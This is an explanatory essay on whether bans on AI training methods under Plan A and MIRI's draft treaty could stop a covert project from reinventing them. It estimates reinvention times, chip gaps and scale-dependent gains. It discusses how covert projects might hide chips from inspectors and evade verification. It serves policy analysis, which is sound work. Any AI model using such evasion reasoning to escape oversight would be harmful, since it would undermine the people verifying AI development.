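# Can a ban on an AI algorithm stop a secret project from reinventing it?

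## What an algorithm ban is, and three ways a secret project could still have the method

Many proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would limit computer chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Some, including Plan A, would also forbid certain methods of building AI systems. Plan A is the subject of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Just after releasing it in July 2026, the group listed the plan's unsolved problems in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, where a reader asked in the comments, "what prevents the secret project from recreating the algorithms which the larger humanity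 tabooed?"

In debates over AI policy, an algorithm is a method for building, training or running an AI system, as distinct from the chips that do the calculating and the trained model, the large file of numbers that training produces. Distillation is a common training method in which a developer collects a large model's answers to many questions, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using about 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though the 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. The method is easy to learn from a short description, but using it requires a larger model to imitate. Rules that guard models therefore face different problems from rules that guard methods.

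An algorithm ban is a law or treaty rule that forbids people to research, use or share a named method or class of methods. A taboo is a prohibition that people follow mainly because they share the norm, whether or not a law backs it. A covert project is a secret AI effort, run by a state or a private group, that works on what a ban forbids. Plan A has elements of both a ban and a taboo. Regulators would decide which algorithms to allow, but the *AI 2040 transparency plan* also relies on a change in motives. Its example is "neuralese", a name for AI reasoning that people cannot read. Many researchers would regret losing the readable reasoning of current models, yet each company has a reason to explore neuralese before a rival does. If every company had to publish its research at once, the discoverer would gain no private advantage, so companies would mostly lose that reason. A covert project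 would still have it, because it would keep its findings secret.

### Why limit methods as well as chips

The case for algorithm bans starts from a simple formula. Researchers describe the resources behind a trained model as

effective compute = computation × algorithmic efficiency

where computation is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform in training, and algorithmic efficiency measures how far each operation goes compared with some earlier method. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a developer with the same chips can train as if the chips had doubled too. A limit on chips holds down one factor and leaves the other free.

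The second factor has grown quickly. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, covering language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year, which most later writers round to three. At this rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who looked only for clusters of 10,000 would miss it. Chips also improve by roughly 1.3 times a year in operations per dollar, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls a little faster than the computation needed.

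Newer estimates are mostly higher, and none is precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times per year, though it takes that range from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six per year, but its results range from one to fifty depending on which family of models the calculation uses. Epoch AI's 2026 essay has the most recent figure, a best guess of ten times per year with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes that the guess covers better training data as well as better methods.

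The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, estimates an even faster rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute yet used to match each level of capability, and one way of averaging the results gives a sixtyfold annual fall. A covert project behind the leaders would also be catching up, but the estimate describes developers who worked in the open and could draw on one another's papers and products. A project in hiding would have fewer of those advantages, and a ban would aim to remove more of them.

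Even the historical rate of improvement is alarming for anyone who relies on chip limits alone, because it compounds. If a country kept the same chips for five years while methods improved threefold a year, those chips would end up doing the work of 243 times as many.

However, the calculation assumes that methods would keep improving at the old pace without more chips, and there is some evidence against that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced. The transformer needed about 6 times less computation for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. On their account, the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data could explain most of the measured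 progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scale, so much of what looked like steady invention may have come from the growth of computing.

Epoch AI's author finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the argument extends their results to 10^23. If the argument holds, it weakens the case for algorithm bans, because a chip limit would by itself slow efficiency growth, and a covert project with few chips would gain less from any compute-dependent method, meaning one that helps only or mainly at large scale.

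### Two proposals

Plan A would let computing grow while holding methods back. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts and spend the following years making AI safe. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's notes on an interview about the plan.

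Plan A deliberately favors progress from more chips over progress from better methods. A reply in the comment thread, posted before the reader's question, argued that algorithms spread to covert projects and computing does not. Progress from bigger legal data centers therefore leaves a covert project behind, while a clever idea may reach the project too. The transparency plan, under which companies would publish nearly all their AI research, accepts that methods will leak, and its main proposed defense is that nobody develop the dangerous ones. This is why the reader's question matters so much to Plan A. A covert project cannot steal a method that no legal laboratory has found, but it can still try to find it alone.

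The AI Futures Project itself lists whether algorithm regulation would work among its unsettled questions, and suggests limiting total computing if it doesn't. Another critic, Tom Davidson, worries that if the deal collapses, the world would hold an enormous stock of chips that only a rule had kept away from dangerous research.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would limit both factors. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a treaty between the United States and China that other states would later join. Signatories would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a limit that about 30 models had exceeded at least tenfold by 2025. They would also move any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100 chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, into monitored facilities. Because better methods and chips would make those limits too generous over time, signatories would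 also restrict research, including work on training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. An international body would monitor some of this research and forbid the rest, but would not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

Under either proposal, somebody has to decide that a method is dangerous before anyone bans it. If the method already exists, some people know it when the ban begins. A ban on a method that does not yet exist has to describe it broadly enough to cover it, and that description gives a covert project a hint, meaning information that a method exists, works or has a certain form, but not the method itself. A researcher who reads that governments have banned a class of training methods learns at least that the governments expected the class to work.

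### Who might run a covert project, and how it could get the method

A ban constrains three kinds of covert project differently. The first is run by a government that signs or passes a ban and secretly breaks it. That government has money, chips, intelligence services and control over the police who would otherwise investigate. The second is run by a state that never accepted the ban. It may keep the project secret for military reasons or because it fears sanctions or attack, but the project breaks no law at home. The third is run by a private group, such as a company or a circle of researchers, which has to hide from its own government and usually has far fewer chips than a state.

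Any of them could come to have a forbidden method by three routes:

- **Retention.** The project's members knew the method before the ban, or kept the papers and code. A ban can forbid them to use it, but it cannot make them forget it.
- **Leakage.** The method reaches the project through publication, people who change jobs, theft or study of a released product. The transparency plan's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published their research, and about 14% even if researchers could not leave the secure site. Its authors add that they are not security experts.
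- **Reinvention.** The project finds the method again without anyone giving it away. It may start from nothing or from hints, and the difference could be large.

Some improvements are easier to transfer by these routes than others. The transparency plan notes that researchers can often memorize an algorithm, whereas large collections of training data are harder to take with them. A former employee of a leading company could describe a new model design from memory, but would probably have to rebuild the data that made the model perform well.

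The table shows how much a domestic ban, meaning a law in one country with no treaty behind it, would obstruct each route. The entries are based on who the law applies to, and they assume the country enforces it honestly against private parties.

| Covert project | Retention | Leakage | Reinvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's own government, in secret | No obstacle: its agencies can keep what they know | Little obstacle: its regulators see the research they inspect | Weak obstacle: it must recruit people willing to break the law |
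| A state that never accepted the ban | No obstacle | Partial obstacle: researchers in the banning country may no longer publish or share | No direct obstacle, but fewer foreign results to build on |
| A private group inside the country | Deterrence only: use becomes a crime | Strongest obstacle: publishing and sharing become crimes | Partial obstacle: research becomes a crime, though small experiments are easy to hide |

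A domestic ban therefore constrains the private group most, which is probably the weakest of the three, and the government that wrote it least. It hinders a foreign state's project a good deal if the banning country's researchers produce most of the new methods and stop sharing them, but much less if the foreign state has strong laboratories of its own.

Treaties are meant to cover both kinds of state project. Under both proposals, the United States and China would check each other's compliance, so a government could no longer rely on controlling its own inspectors. For states that stay outside, MIRI's draft would permit signatories to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Those measures depend on someone finding the project, and they do not remove knowledge of the method.

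### What it would mean for a ban to work

People who argue over whether an algorithm ban could work often have different standards in mind. The strictest is prevention, which means that no covert project ever has the method. A ban fails this standard if even one route to the method stays open, and retention alone is enough if thousands of people knew the method before the ban. Prevention is a more reasonable hope for methods that nobody has found yet, provided that reinvention is hard.

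Delay is a more modest standard, and the one Plan A needs. Alexander thinks the agreement would probably fall apart if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years, so he concludes that they should plan to finish what they want to do with it, chiefly making AI safe, within a decade or two. If that took ten years, a ban that held a covert project back for the same ten years would succeed even if the project reinvented the method in the eleventh. Replies to critics in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) put the chance of a covert project reaching AI above the level of top human experts, undetected and before 2040, at around 10%, against about 50% that the deal itself would dissolve or badly weaken by then. The delay from a ban also has to be measured against how long the project would have taken without it. If a shortage of chips would have held the project back for ten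 years anyway, the ban on methods has added no delay.

A ban could also succeed by forcing a secret project to stay small or become easier to detect. Suppose a banned method cuts the computation needed to train a dangerous model tenfold, and a project using it needs 1,000 chips. By the effective-compute formula, a project without the method needs 10,000 chips to train the same model in the same time, along with the electricity, buildings and staff to run them. It can build the larger site and risk being revealed by satellites, customs records or informants, or it can keep to 1,000 chips and train for ten times as long. Reinventing the method would remove this disadvantage, so by this standard the ban's value depends on how many chips, people and years the project would need to reinvent it.

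## Models of how long reinvention would take

### Multiple discovery

Past inventions give some reason to think a secret project could reinvent a banned algorithm, because several people have often found the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, sociologists at Columbia University, published a list of 148 such cases. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railroad. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they wrote, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the paper containing the list, concludes that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, regardless of who the inventor is.

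By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had a longer list of 261 examples, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He had also noticed that scholars had repeatedly arrived at the idea of multiple discovery independently. The essay's more recent cases include the integrated circuit (Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, 1959) and the jet engine (Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, 1930s). Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that in most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases, the inventions came within the same decade, which is about as long as a ban would need to last under Plan A.

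*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on the same theme, points out that if discoveries are inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable. A government that kept a few brilliant researchers away from a banned method would then gain little, because somebody else would find it.

However, these lists leave out inventions that only one person made, so they cannot show what share of inventions someone else would have reinvented. They also come from open fields, where rival inventors read the same journals, bought the same parts and heard about the same problems.

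Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) treats a discovery as inevitable only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. A ban does little about the first condition, since existing papers and chips would remain, but it can do a lot about the second. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would enforce its limits on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If that worked, most of the people who might have found a dangerous method would be working on something else.

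Some invented numbers show how much this could change. Suppose that in an open field, an average of two teams would find any given method within five years, at random and independently. At least one team then succeeds 86% of the time, and 69% of the methods found have more than one discoverer. An observer would reasonably call that field's discoveries inevitable. Now suppose a ban removes 99% of the searchers and the expected number of discoverers falls in proportion, from 2 to 0.02. The chance that anyone finds the method within five years then drops from 86% to 2%. A long list of multiple discoveries, like Ogburn and Thomas's, therefore doesn't show that a ban would fail.

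### A simple model

The weak step in that example is "in proportion". A group with 1% of a field's researchers may do much better than 1% as well as the field, because large fields waste effort. A simple formula allows for this:

h = h0 × s^a × k

- **h** is the rate at which the covert project finds the method, in finds per year. The average wait is 1/h years, and the chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−h × t).
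- **h0** is the same rate for the whole field before the ban.
- **s** is the project's research effort as a share of what the whole field used to put in.
- **a** sets the strength of diminishing returns. At a = 1, a project with 1% of the effort has 1% of the field's rate. At a = 0.5 it has 10%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.
- **k** is the boost from a hint, and equals 1 if the project has none.

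Suppose the open field would find a method in about a year (h0 = 1) and a project has 1% of the field's effort. With a = 0.5 and no hint, h is 0.1, so the average wait is 10 years and the chance of success within 3 years is 26%. A hint that makes the search five times faster (k = 5) cuts the average wait to 2 years and raises the three-year chance to 78%.

If reinvention takes 10 years on average, half of secret projects would succeed within 7 years and 63% within 10. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and 86% would succeed within 20 years.

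These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a banned AI method. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values of h0 = 1, s = 0.01, a = 0.5 and k = 1. Each entry gives the average wait and the chance of success within 3 years.

| Input | Value that helps the project | Value that hurts the project |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field's rate, h0 | 2 a year: 5 years, 45% | 0.2 a year: 50 years, 6% |
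| Project's share, s | 0.014: 8 years, 30% | 0.001: 32 years, 9% |
| Diminishing returns, a | 0.25: 3 years, 61% | 1: 100 years, 3% |
| Hint, k | 5: 2 years, 78% | 1: 10 years, 26% |

Over these ranges, diminishing returns affect the average wait most, changing it about 32-fold. The field's own rate changes it tenfold, the hint fivefold and the project's share less than fourfold. Diminishing returns also matter more for smaller projects. Raising a from 0.25 to 1 slows a project with a tenth of the field's effort about 6-fold, and one with a thousandth 178-fold.

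The value of a depends on why the field succeeded. If a hundred teams were all trying the same few obvious ideas, most of them added little and a is low. If the field found the method by running thousands of different experiments, most of which failed, a is close to 1 and a small project is at a large disadvantage. Experiments in which people or AI systems try to reinvent a known method can provide some evidence about k, and a later section covers them.

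The model's results also can't be added up over many projects. With a = 0.5, a hundred projects with 1% of the effort each would together find the method ten times faster than the field they make up, which makes no sense. Diminishing returns come partly from duplicated work, and covert projects that can't talk to one another would duplicate a lot of it. So if ten such projects existed, the chance that at least one succeeded within 3 years would be between the 26% for a single project and the 95% for ten independent ones.

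A steady rate is another simplification, because Merton's first condition, the stock of knowledge and tools, improves with time. Under Plan A, legal companies would continue to publish research that a covert project could read. If the project's rate started at 0.1 a year and doubled every three years, its chance of success within 10 years would be 98%, compared with 63% at a steady rate. A ban that also stops the neighboring research, as MIRI's draft tries to do, would slow this growth.

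### The AI Futures Project's estimates

A better figure than the invented 1% would come from estimating how much computing power a covert project could acquire. *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, makes such an estimate. Its main estimate, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, is that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval). This assumes that China makes a competent effort starting a year before the deal, that the United States makes a competent attempt to stop it, and that no unambiguous evidence of a violation reaches the United States.

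The upper end is close to the share of chips that inspectors would probably miss. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5%.

The reader gives the supplement's median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. One of the plan's authors replied that this figure does not allow for detection. One branch of the scenario uses a smaller project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That share is well inside the interval.

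Half a million chips may be plausible, since smugglers have already moved about that many past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. But those smugglers did not face a treaty that had Chinese officials helping to look for the chips, and the chips presumably went to many buyers, not to one hidden site.

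The AI Futures Project also estimates how much a shortage of chips would slow a takeoff, or intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make a takeoff 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The group attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

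This number can provide an estimate of the exponent a in the simple model. If a tenth of the computing power gives a sixth of the speed, then 0.1^a = 1/6, so a is about 0.78. The ends of the interval give 0.54 and 0.90. The next table uses these values for a project with 1/400 of the field's resources, the share in the scenario branch, and keeps h0 = 1.

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Implied a | Average wait, no hint | Chance within 10 years, no hint | Chance within 10 years, k = 5 |
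|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.54 | 26 years | 32% | 85% |
| 6 times | 0.78 | 106 years | 9% | 38% |
| 8 times | 0.90 | 224 years | 4% | 20% |

On the group's central guess, a ban looks fairly strong. If the open field would have found a method in a year, the project would have about a 90% chance of not finding it within a decade. A good hint lowers that chance to about 60%.

These results are very uncertain, because the group made its estimate for a single tenfold cut, and a 400-fold cut equals more than two and a half of those. The table applies the same proportional slowdown to each further cut, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Below some size, a project may be unable to run the important experiments, and the wait would be longer. Or the useful experiments may be small enough to run on half a million chips, and the wait would be much shorter. The next section covers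 how much computing power it took to find past methods.

The estimate also concerns AI systems doing research, where chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. In a project staffed by people, a cut in chips slows only the experiments. In the model, s stands for research effort of every kind, and a state could easily hide 0.25% of the world's chips while employing 2% of the world's good researchers, or the reverse.

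### The 400-fold gap

Another way to judge a covert project is to ask how much better its methods would have to become to make up for its missing chips. Half a million H100e against 200 million is a gap of 400 times. If methods improve threefold a year, the time needed to close it is

ln 400 / ln 3 ≈ 5.5 years

By then the project's chips would do as much useful work as all the world's chips did at the start. The project's size doesn't change the answer much. A project with 1.4% of the world's chips would need 3.9 years, and one with 0.1% would need 6.3. The rate of improvement matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. At twofold a year, the gap takes 8.6 years to close. At tenfold, Epoch AI's recent best guess, it takes 2.6.

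The biggest problem with the extrapolation is that the threefold yearly rate comes from an open field, and a project left to its own research would be slower. If a 400-fold shortage of chips makes research 106 times slower, as in the middle row of the table, the extrapolation gives about 580 years to close the gap, which is not credible.

A more sensible estimate can be drawn from a comment by a Plan A co-author at the AI Futures Project. Replying to a critic who suggested dismantling the world's chip factories, the co-author described a covert project with perhaps 100,000 chips that makes 10- to 100-fold algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040, and added that it wasn't obvious how such a situation would turn out. At that pace, closing a 400-fold gap would take 13 to 26 years. That is longer than Plan A's pause, though not by much at the lower end, and the pace comes from a hypothetical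 story rather than a measurement.

The chips would not last that long either. The same critic thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. A project that couldn't replace them would fall further behind as it tried to catch up. Under Plan A, the gap would widen even if no chips broke, because the legal world keeps building data centers.

On the other hand, the project doesn't have to match the whole world. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario are used for AI research, so the gap in research computing is 200-fold, or 4.8 years at the old pace, and no single company owns all of those chips. If the largest legal developer had 5% of the world's chips, the project would be 20 times smaller than its biggest rival, and 2.7 years of threefold annual progress would cover that. MIRI's draft limits a training run to 10^24 operations. The project's 500,000 H100e, each doing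 roughly 10^15 operations a second, could perform that many in about half an hour, so the limit would not constrain the project unless inspectors found its chips.

Competition between American and Chinese companies is an imperfect check on these conversions. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If a threefold gap equals one year, a 16-fold gap should equal two and a half years. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the gap in chips alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close roughly half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models.

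The leader's 16-fold advantage amounts to 13 months rather than 30 because the Americans have been adding chips as well as improving methods. A 16-fold gap that equals 13 months implies growth of about 13-fold a year, which is what one would get if computing grew a little over fourfold while methods improved threefold. At that rate, a 400-fold gap is about 28 months, so a covert project with half a million chips and current methods would start roughly where the leaders had been a bit more than two years before. With a fixed stock of chips, it could then advance only by improving its methods, at the slower threefold rate.

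Chinese companies also have an advantage over a secret project because they don't have to hide. Scher and colleagues similarly expect followers that no agreement restrains to catch up quickly. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next country would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

### One large method

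Algorithmic progress is uneven from year to year. One estimate is that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a secret project starting with a 400-fold gap reinvented one banned method as good as the transformer, it would still face a 56-fold gap. Three such methods would almost close the gap, since 7.2 × 7.2 × 7.2 is 373. Reinvention narrows the gap only if legal developers obey the ban and don't use the methods themselves.

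If a project needs three finds, one after another, and each comes at the rate from the first worked example, 0.1 a year, the chance of making all three within 10 years is 8%. With a hint that raises the rate to 0.5 a year, the chance is 88%. Hints matter more here than they did for a single method because the project needs several successes.

The transformer's gain also grew with scale, reaching 26 times in one comparison with the older LSTM design. A gain that large closes more than half of the gap, but a covert project training small models might not get it. The AI Futures Project would like to exploit this dependence on scale. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* asks how governments could steer research toward methods that work well at large scale and badly at small scale, which would help only the legal companies.

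Some critics of Plan A worry less about three discoveries the size of the transformer than about a single, far larger one. One of them argued in the discussion of the scenario that researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another commenter assumed that running a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If that is right, half a million H100s could run half a million brains once someone found the algorithm. The 400-fold calculation does not address this risk, because a project that made such a discovery would not need to catch up with anybody.

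The simple model gives some reason to think reinvention would be slow. AI researchers have wanted a radically more efficient learning algorithm for well over ten years, with most of the world's chips and talent behind them, and have not found one. If the field's rate had been 0.3 a year, the chance of ten years without success would have been only 5%, so the rate was probably lower. Even at 0.3, a project with 1% of the effort and a = 0.5 would wait 33 years on average. The rate could still rise in future, particularly once AI systems do much of the searching.

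## How much computing power new methods take to discover

Reinventing a method takes experiments, and a project with few chips can only run small ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the number of computing operations used to develop 36 methods that later went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. Barnett works at MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. For each method, Barnett added up the estimated operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it.

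Many of the methods took little computation to develop. Google's researchers developed the transformer with about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight H100s running at full speed could repeat that work in about an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. Most of those nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which can be checked without training a full model. Some methods with small totals still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The developers of one technique for splitting training across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, though a small project would have little use for that technique.

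Barnett then worked out how many of the methods would have been possible under a limit on computing power. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips.

MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations for a training run is much looser than either. The most compute-intensive method in the catalogue took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, and all 36 together took about 1.5 × 10^24. A covert project with 500,000 H100e, the size in the AI Futures Project's scenario, could run all of those experiments in under an hour at full speed. A private group with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need about three years.

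These totals understate the computing power the research used, because they cover only the experiments that reached the final papers. They leave out failed ideas, early exploration, the earlier work that each method built on, and later tests at larger scale. If there were 100 unreported failures of the same size for every success, the state project would need three or four days and the private group about 300 years. The unreported share may well be large. The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research computing would make progress six times slower, which is hard to believe if finding useful methods takes only as much computing power as the papers report.

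However, researchers with few chips would probably waste less computing power. Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small systems. DeepSeek, which had to work around American export controls, may be an example. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips to train a Llama model that performed about as well or slightly worse.

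The computation needed to discover new methods is also growing. Among methods that used more than a negligible amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold a year. If that continues, discovering the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. This would put new methods out of reach of a small private group, but a state project with half a million chips could still do that much computation in about half an hour.

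### Methods that pay off only at scale

Barnett's count gives a method that slightly reduces the computing power needed for training the same weight as the transformer. Researchers compare the value of methods by their compute-equivalent gain, f, the factor by which a single method raises algorithmic efficiency. This gain can vary with C, the number of operations that training would take without the method.

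For a compute-independent method, f is about the same at every scale. For a compute-dependent method, f grows with C and can be below 1 at small scales, which means the method makes training worse at those scales.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known methods this way, mostly using results from the papers that introduced them. The three largest gains all belonged to methods they classed as compute-dependent:

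- the transformer, at 20 to 50 times
- mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for each word, at 7 to 11 times
- sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, at about 5 to 7 times

The compute-independent methods produced much smaller gains. Rotary position embedding, which encodes word order, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a workable range, each produced a gain of about 1.7 times.

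The team then trained two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Sparse attention was harmful in the smaller model, with a gain of 0.52, but nearly harmless in the larger one, with a gain of 0.96. The gain from multi-query attention, a memory-saving variant, was 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger. Three compute-independent methods had a combined gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger.

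These results only weakly support the classification. Neither compute-dependent method beat the baseline, and the gains that were supposed to stay constant shrank by half. The team did not compare the transformer with an older design or test mixture of experts, so the evidence for the largest gains comes from earlier papers. The experiment does show how a small project could go wrong, because a researcher who screened ideas only on the smaller model would have rejected sparse attention.

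*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has better evidence because its researchers trained both the transformer and the older LSTM design at many sizes. They first removed one modern component at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

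Next they fitted a curve to each design's results:

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

Here A is a constant for each design, and α measures how quickly error falls as computation grows. They found α = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C.

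The researchers extended the curves to about 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction to the balance between model size and training data accounted for 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of only 2.6.

The total depends heavily on the slopes. When the researchers widened or narrowed the gap between the two values of α by 25%, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The two compute-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case.

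### Why the starting point matters

Measured progress also depends on the reference model, the older design that researchers compare new ones with. Suppose developers add mixture of experts to the transformer, then train larger and larger versions without inventing anything else. Efficiency appears to improve 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over it keeps growing with scale. But it doubles only once compared with an ordinary transformer, because the researchers assume that mixture of experts makes a transformer twice as efficient at every scale.

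A covert project would start with the transformer, which everybody knows, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM doesn't show how fast the project could improve. The number of chips it had would also be roughly fixed. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the LSTM results to estimate progress at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when computation also grew. At the slower rate, the covert project would need a little over nine years to close its 400-fold gap with the rest of the world, instead of five and a half.

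Even this is probably too fast, since nearly all the progress at a fixed scale came from one change, the switch to the transformer. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that the transformer, once properly tuned, has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His guess excludes gains from better training data and tricks for handling long texts. At 30% a year, the 400-fold gap would take about 23 years to close.

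### Does 90% of progress depend on scale?

In the debate over Plan A, one participant said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and took this as a reason not to fear small laboratories. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar figure, 88%, measured in orders of magnitude because gains multiply.

The 90% figure depends somewhat on how the other methods are classified. If better data (about 3 times) and better tokenizers, which split text into pieces (about 1.7 times), count as compute-independent gains, the compute-dependent share falls to 74%. Forethought argues that mixture of experts should count as compute-dependent, citing one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations. Counting it that way raises the share from 90% to 97%, even with the original estimate of a twofold gain. So 90% is a fair summary for pretraining up to 2023, if the curves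 hold at scales far beyond the experiments.

A small project might still be able to discover these methods. Sanderson and colleagues say that their classification describes the scale at which a method helps, and that researchers often find compute-dependent methods in small experiments. The next table lists the operations in Barnett's catalogue alongside the gains estimated in the other two studies.

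| Method | Operations used to develop it | Gain in training efficiency | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 20–50 times at 2017 scale, 352 times at 2023 scale | Yes |
| Chinchilla correction | 1 × 10^23 | 3.7 times at 2023 scale | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | 1 × 10^23 (DeepSeek's version) | 2–11 times | Probably |
| Rotary position embedding | 1 × 10^20 | About 1.7 times | No |
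| RMSNorm, a simpler layer normalization | 1 × 10^20 | Under 2 times | No |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a chip | 6 × 10^20 | None in operations, 2–4 times in speed | No |

Most of the methods that took little compute to develop contributed little progress, which is consistent with the 90% claim. The exception is the transformer, which accounts for 72% of the measured progress and took among the least compute to develop of any method in the catalogue. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is therefore the best evidence both that progress depends on scale and that a small team can find the method anyway. But it is only one case, and the transformer's advantage was easy to spot because it was already far more efficient than its rivals at translation when Google tested it on eight chips. The Chinchilla correction was harder to find because the error it fixed hardly mattered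 until training runs became very large.

A future method may be more like Chinchilla. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some methods may hurt small models and help large ones. A project could easily discard such a method after testing it only on small models. It could also make the opposite mistake. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

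These problems would hinder a private group more than a state. In a month, 500,000 H100e could in principle perform about 10^27 operations, roughly 50 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. With that much computing power, a state project could benefit from every compute-dependent method known today. It would lack only methods that need larger runs, such as the 10^32-operation runs that companies operating legally would do by 2035 under Plan A.

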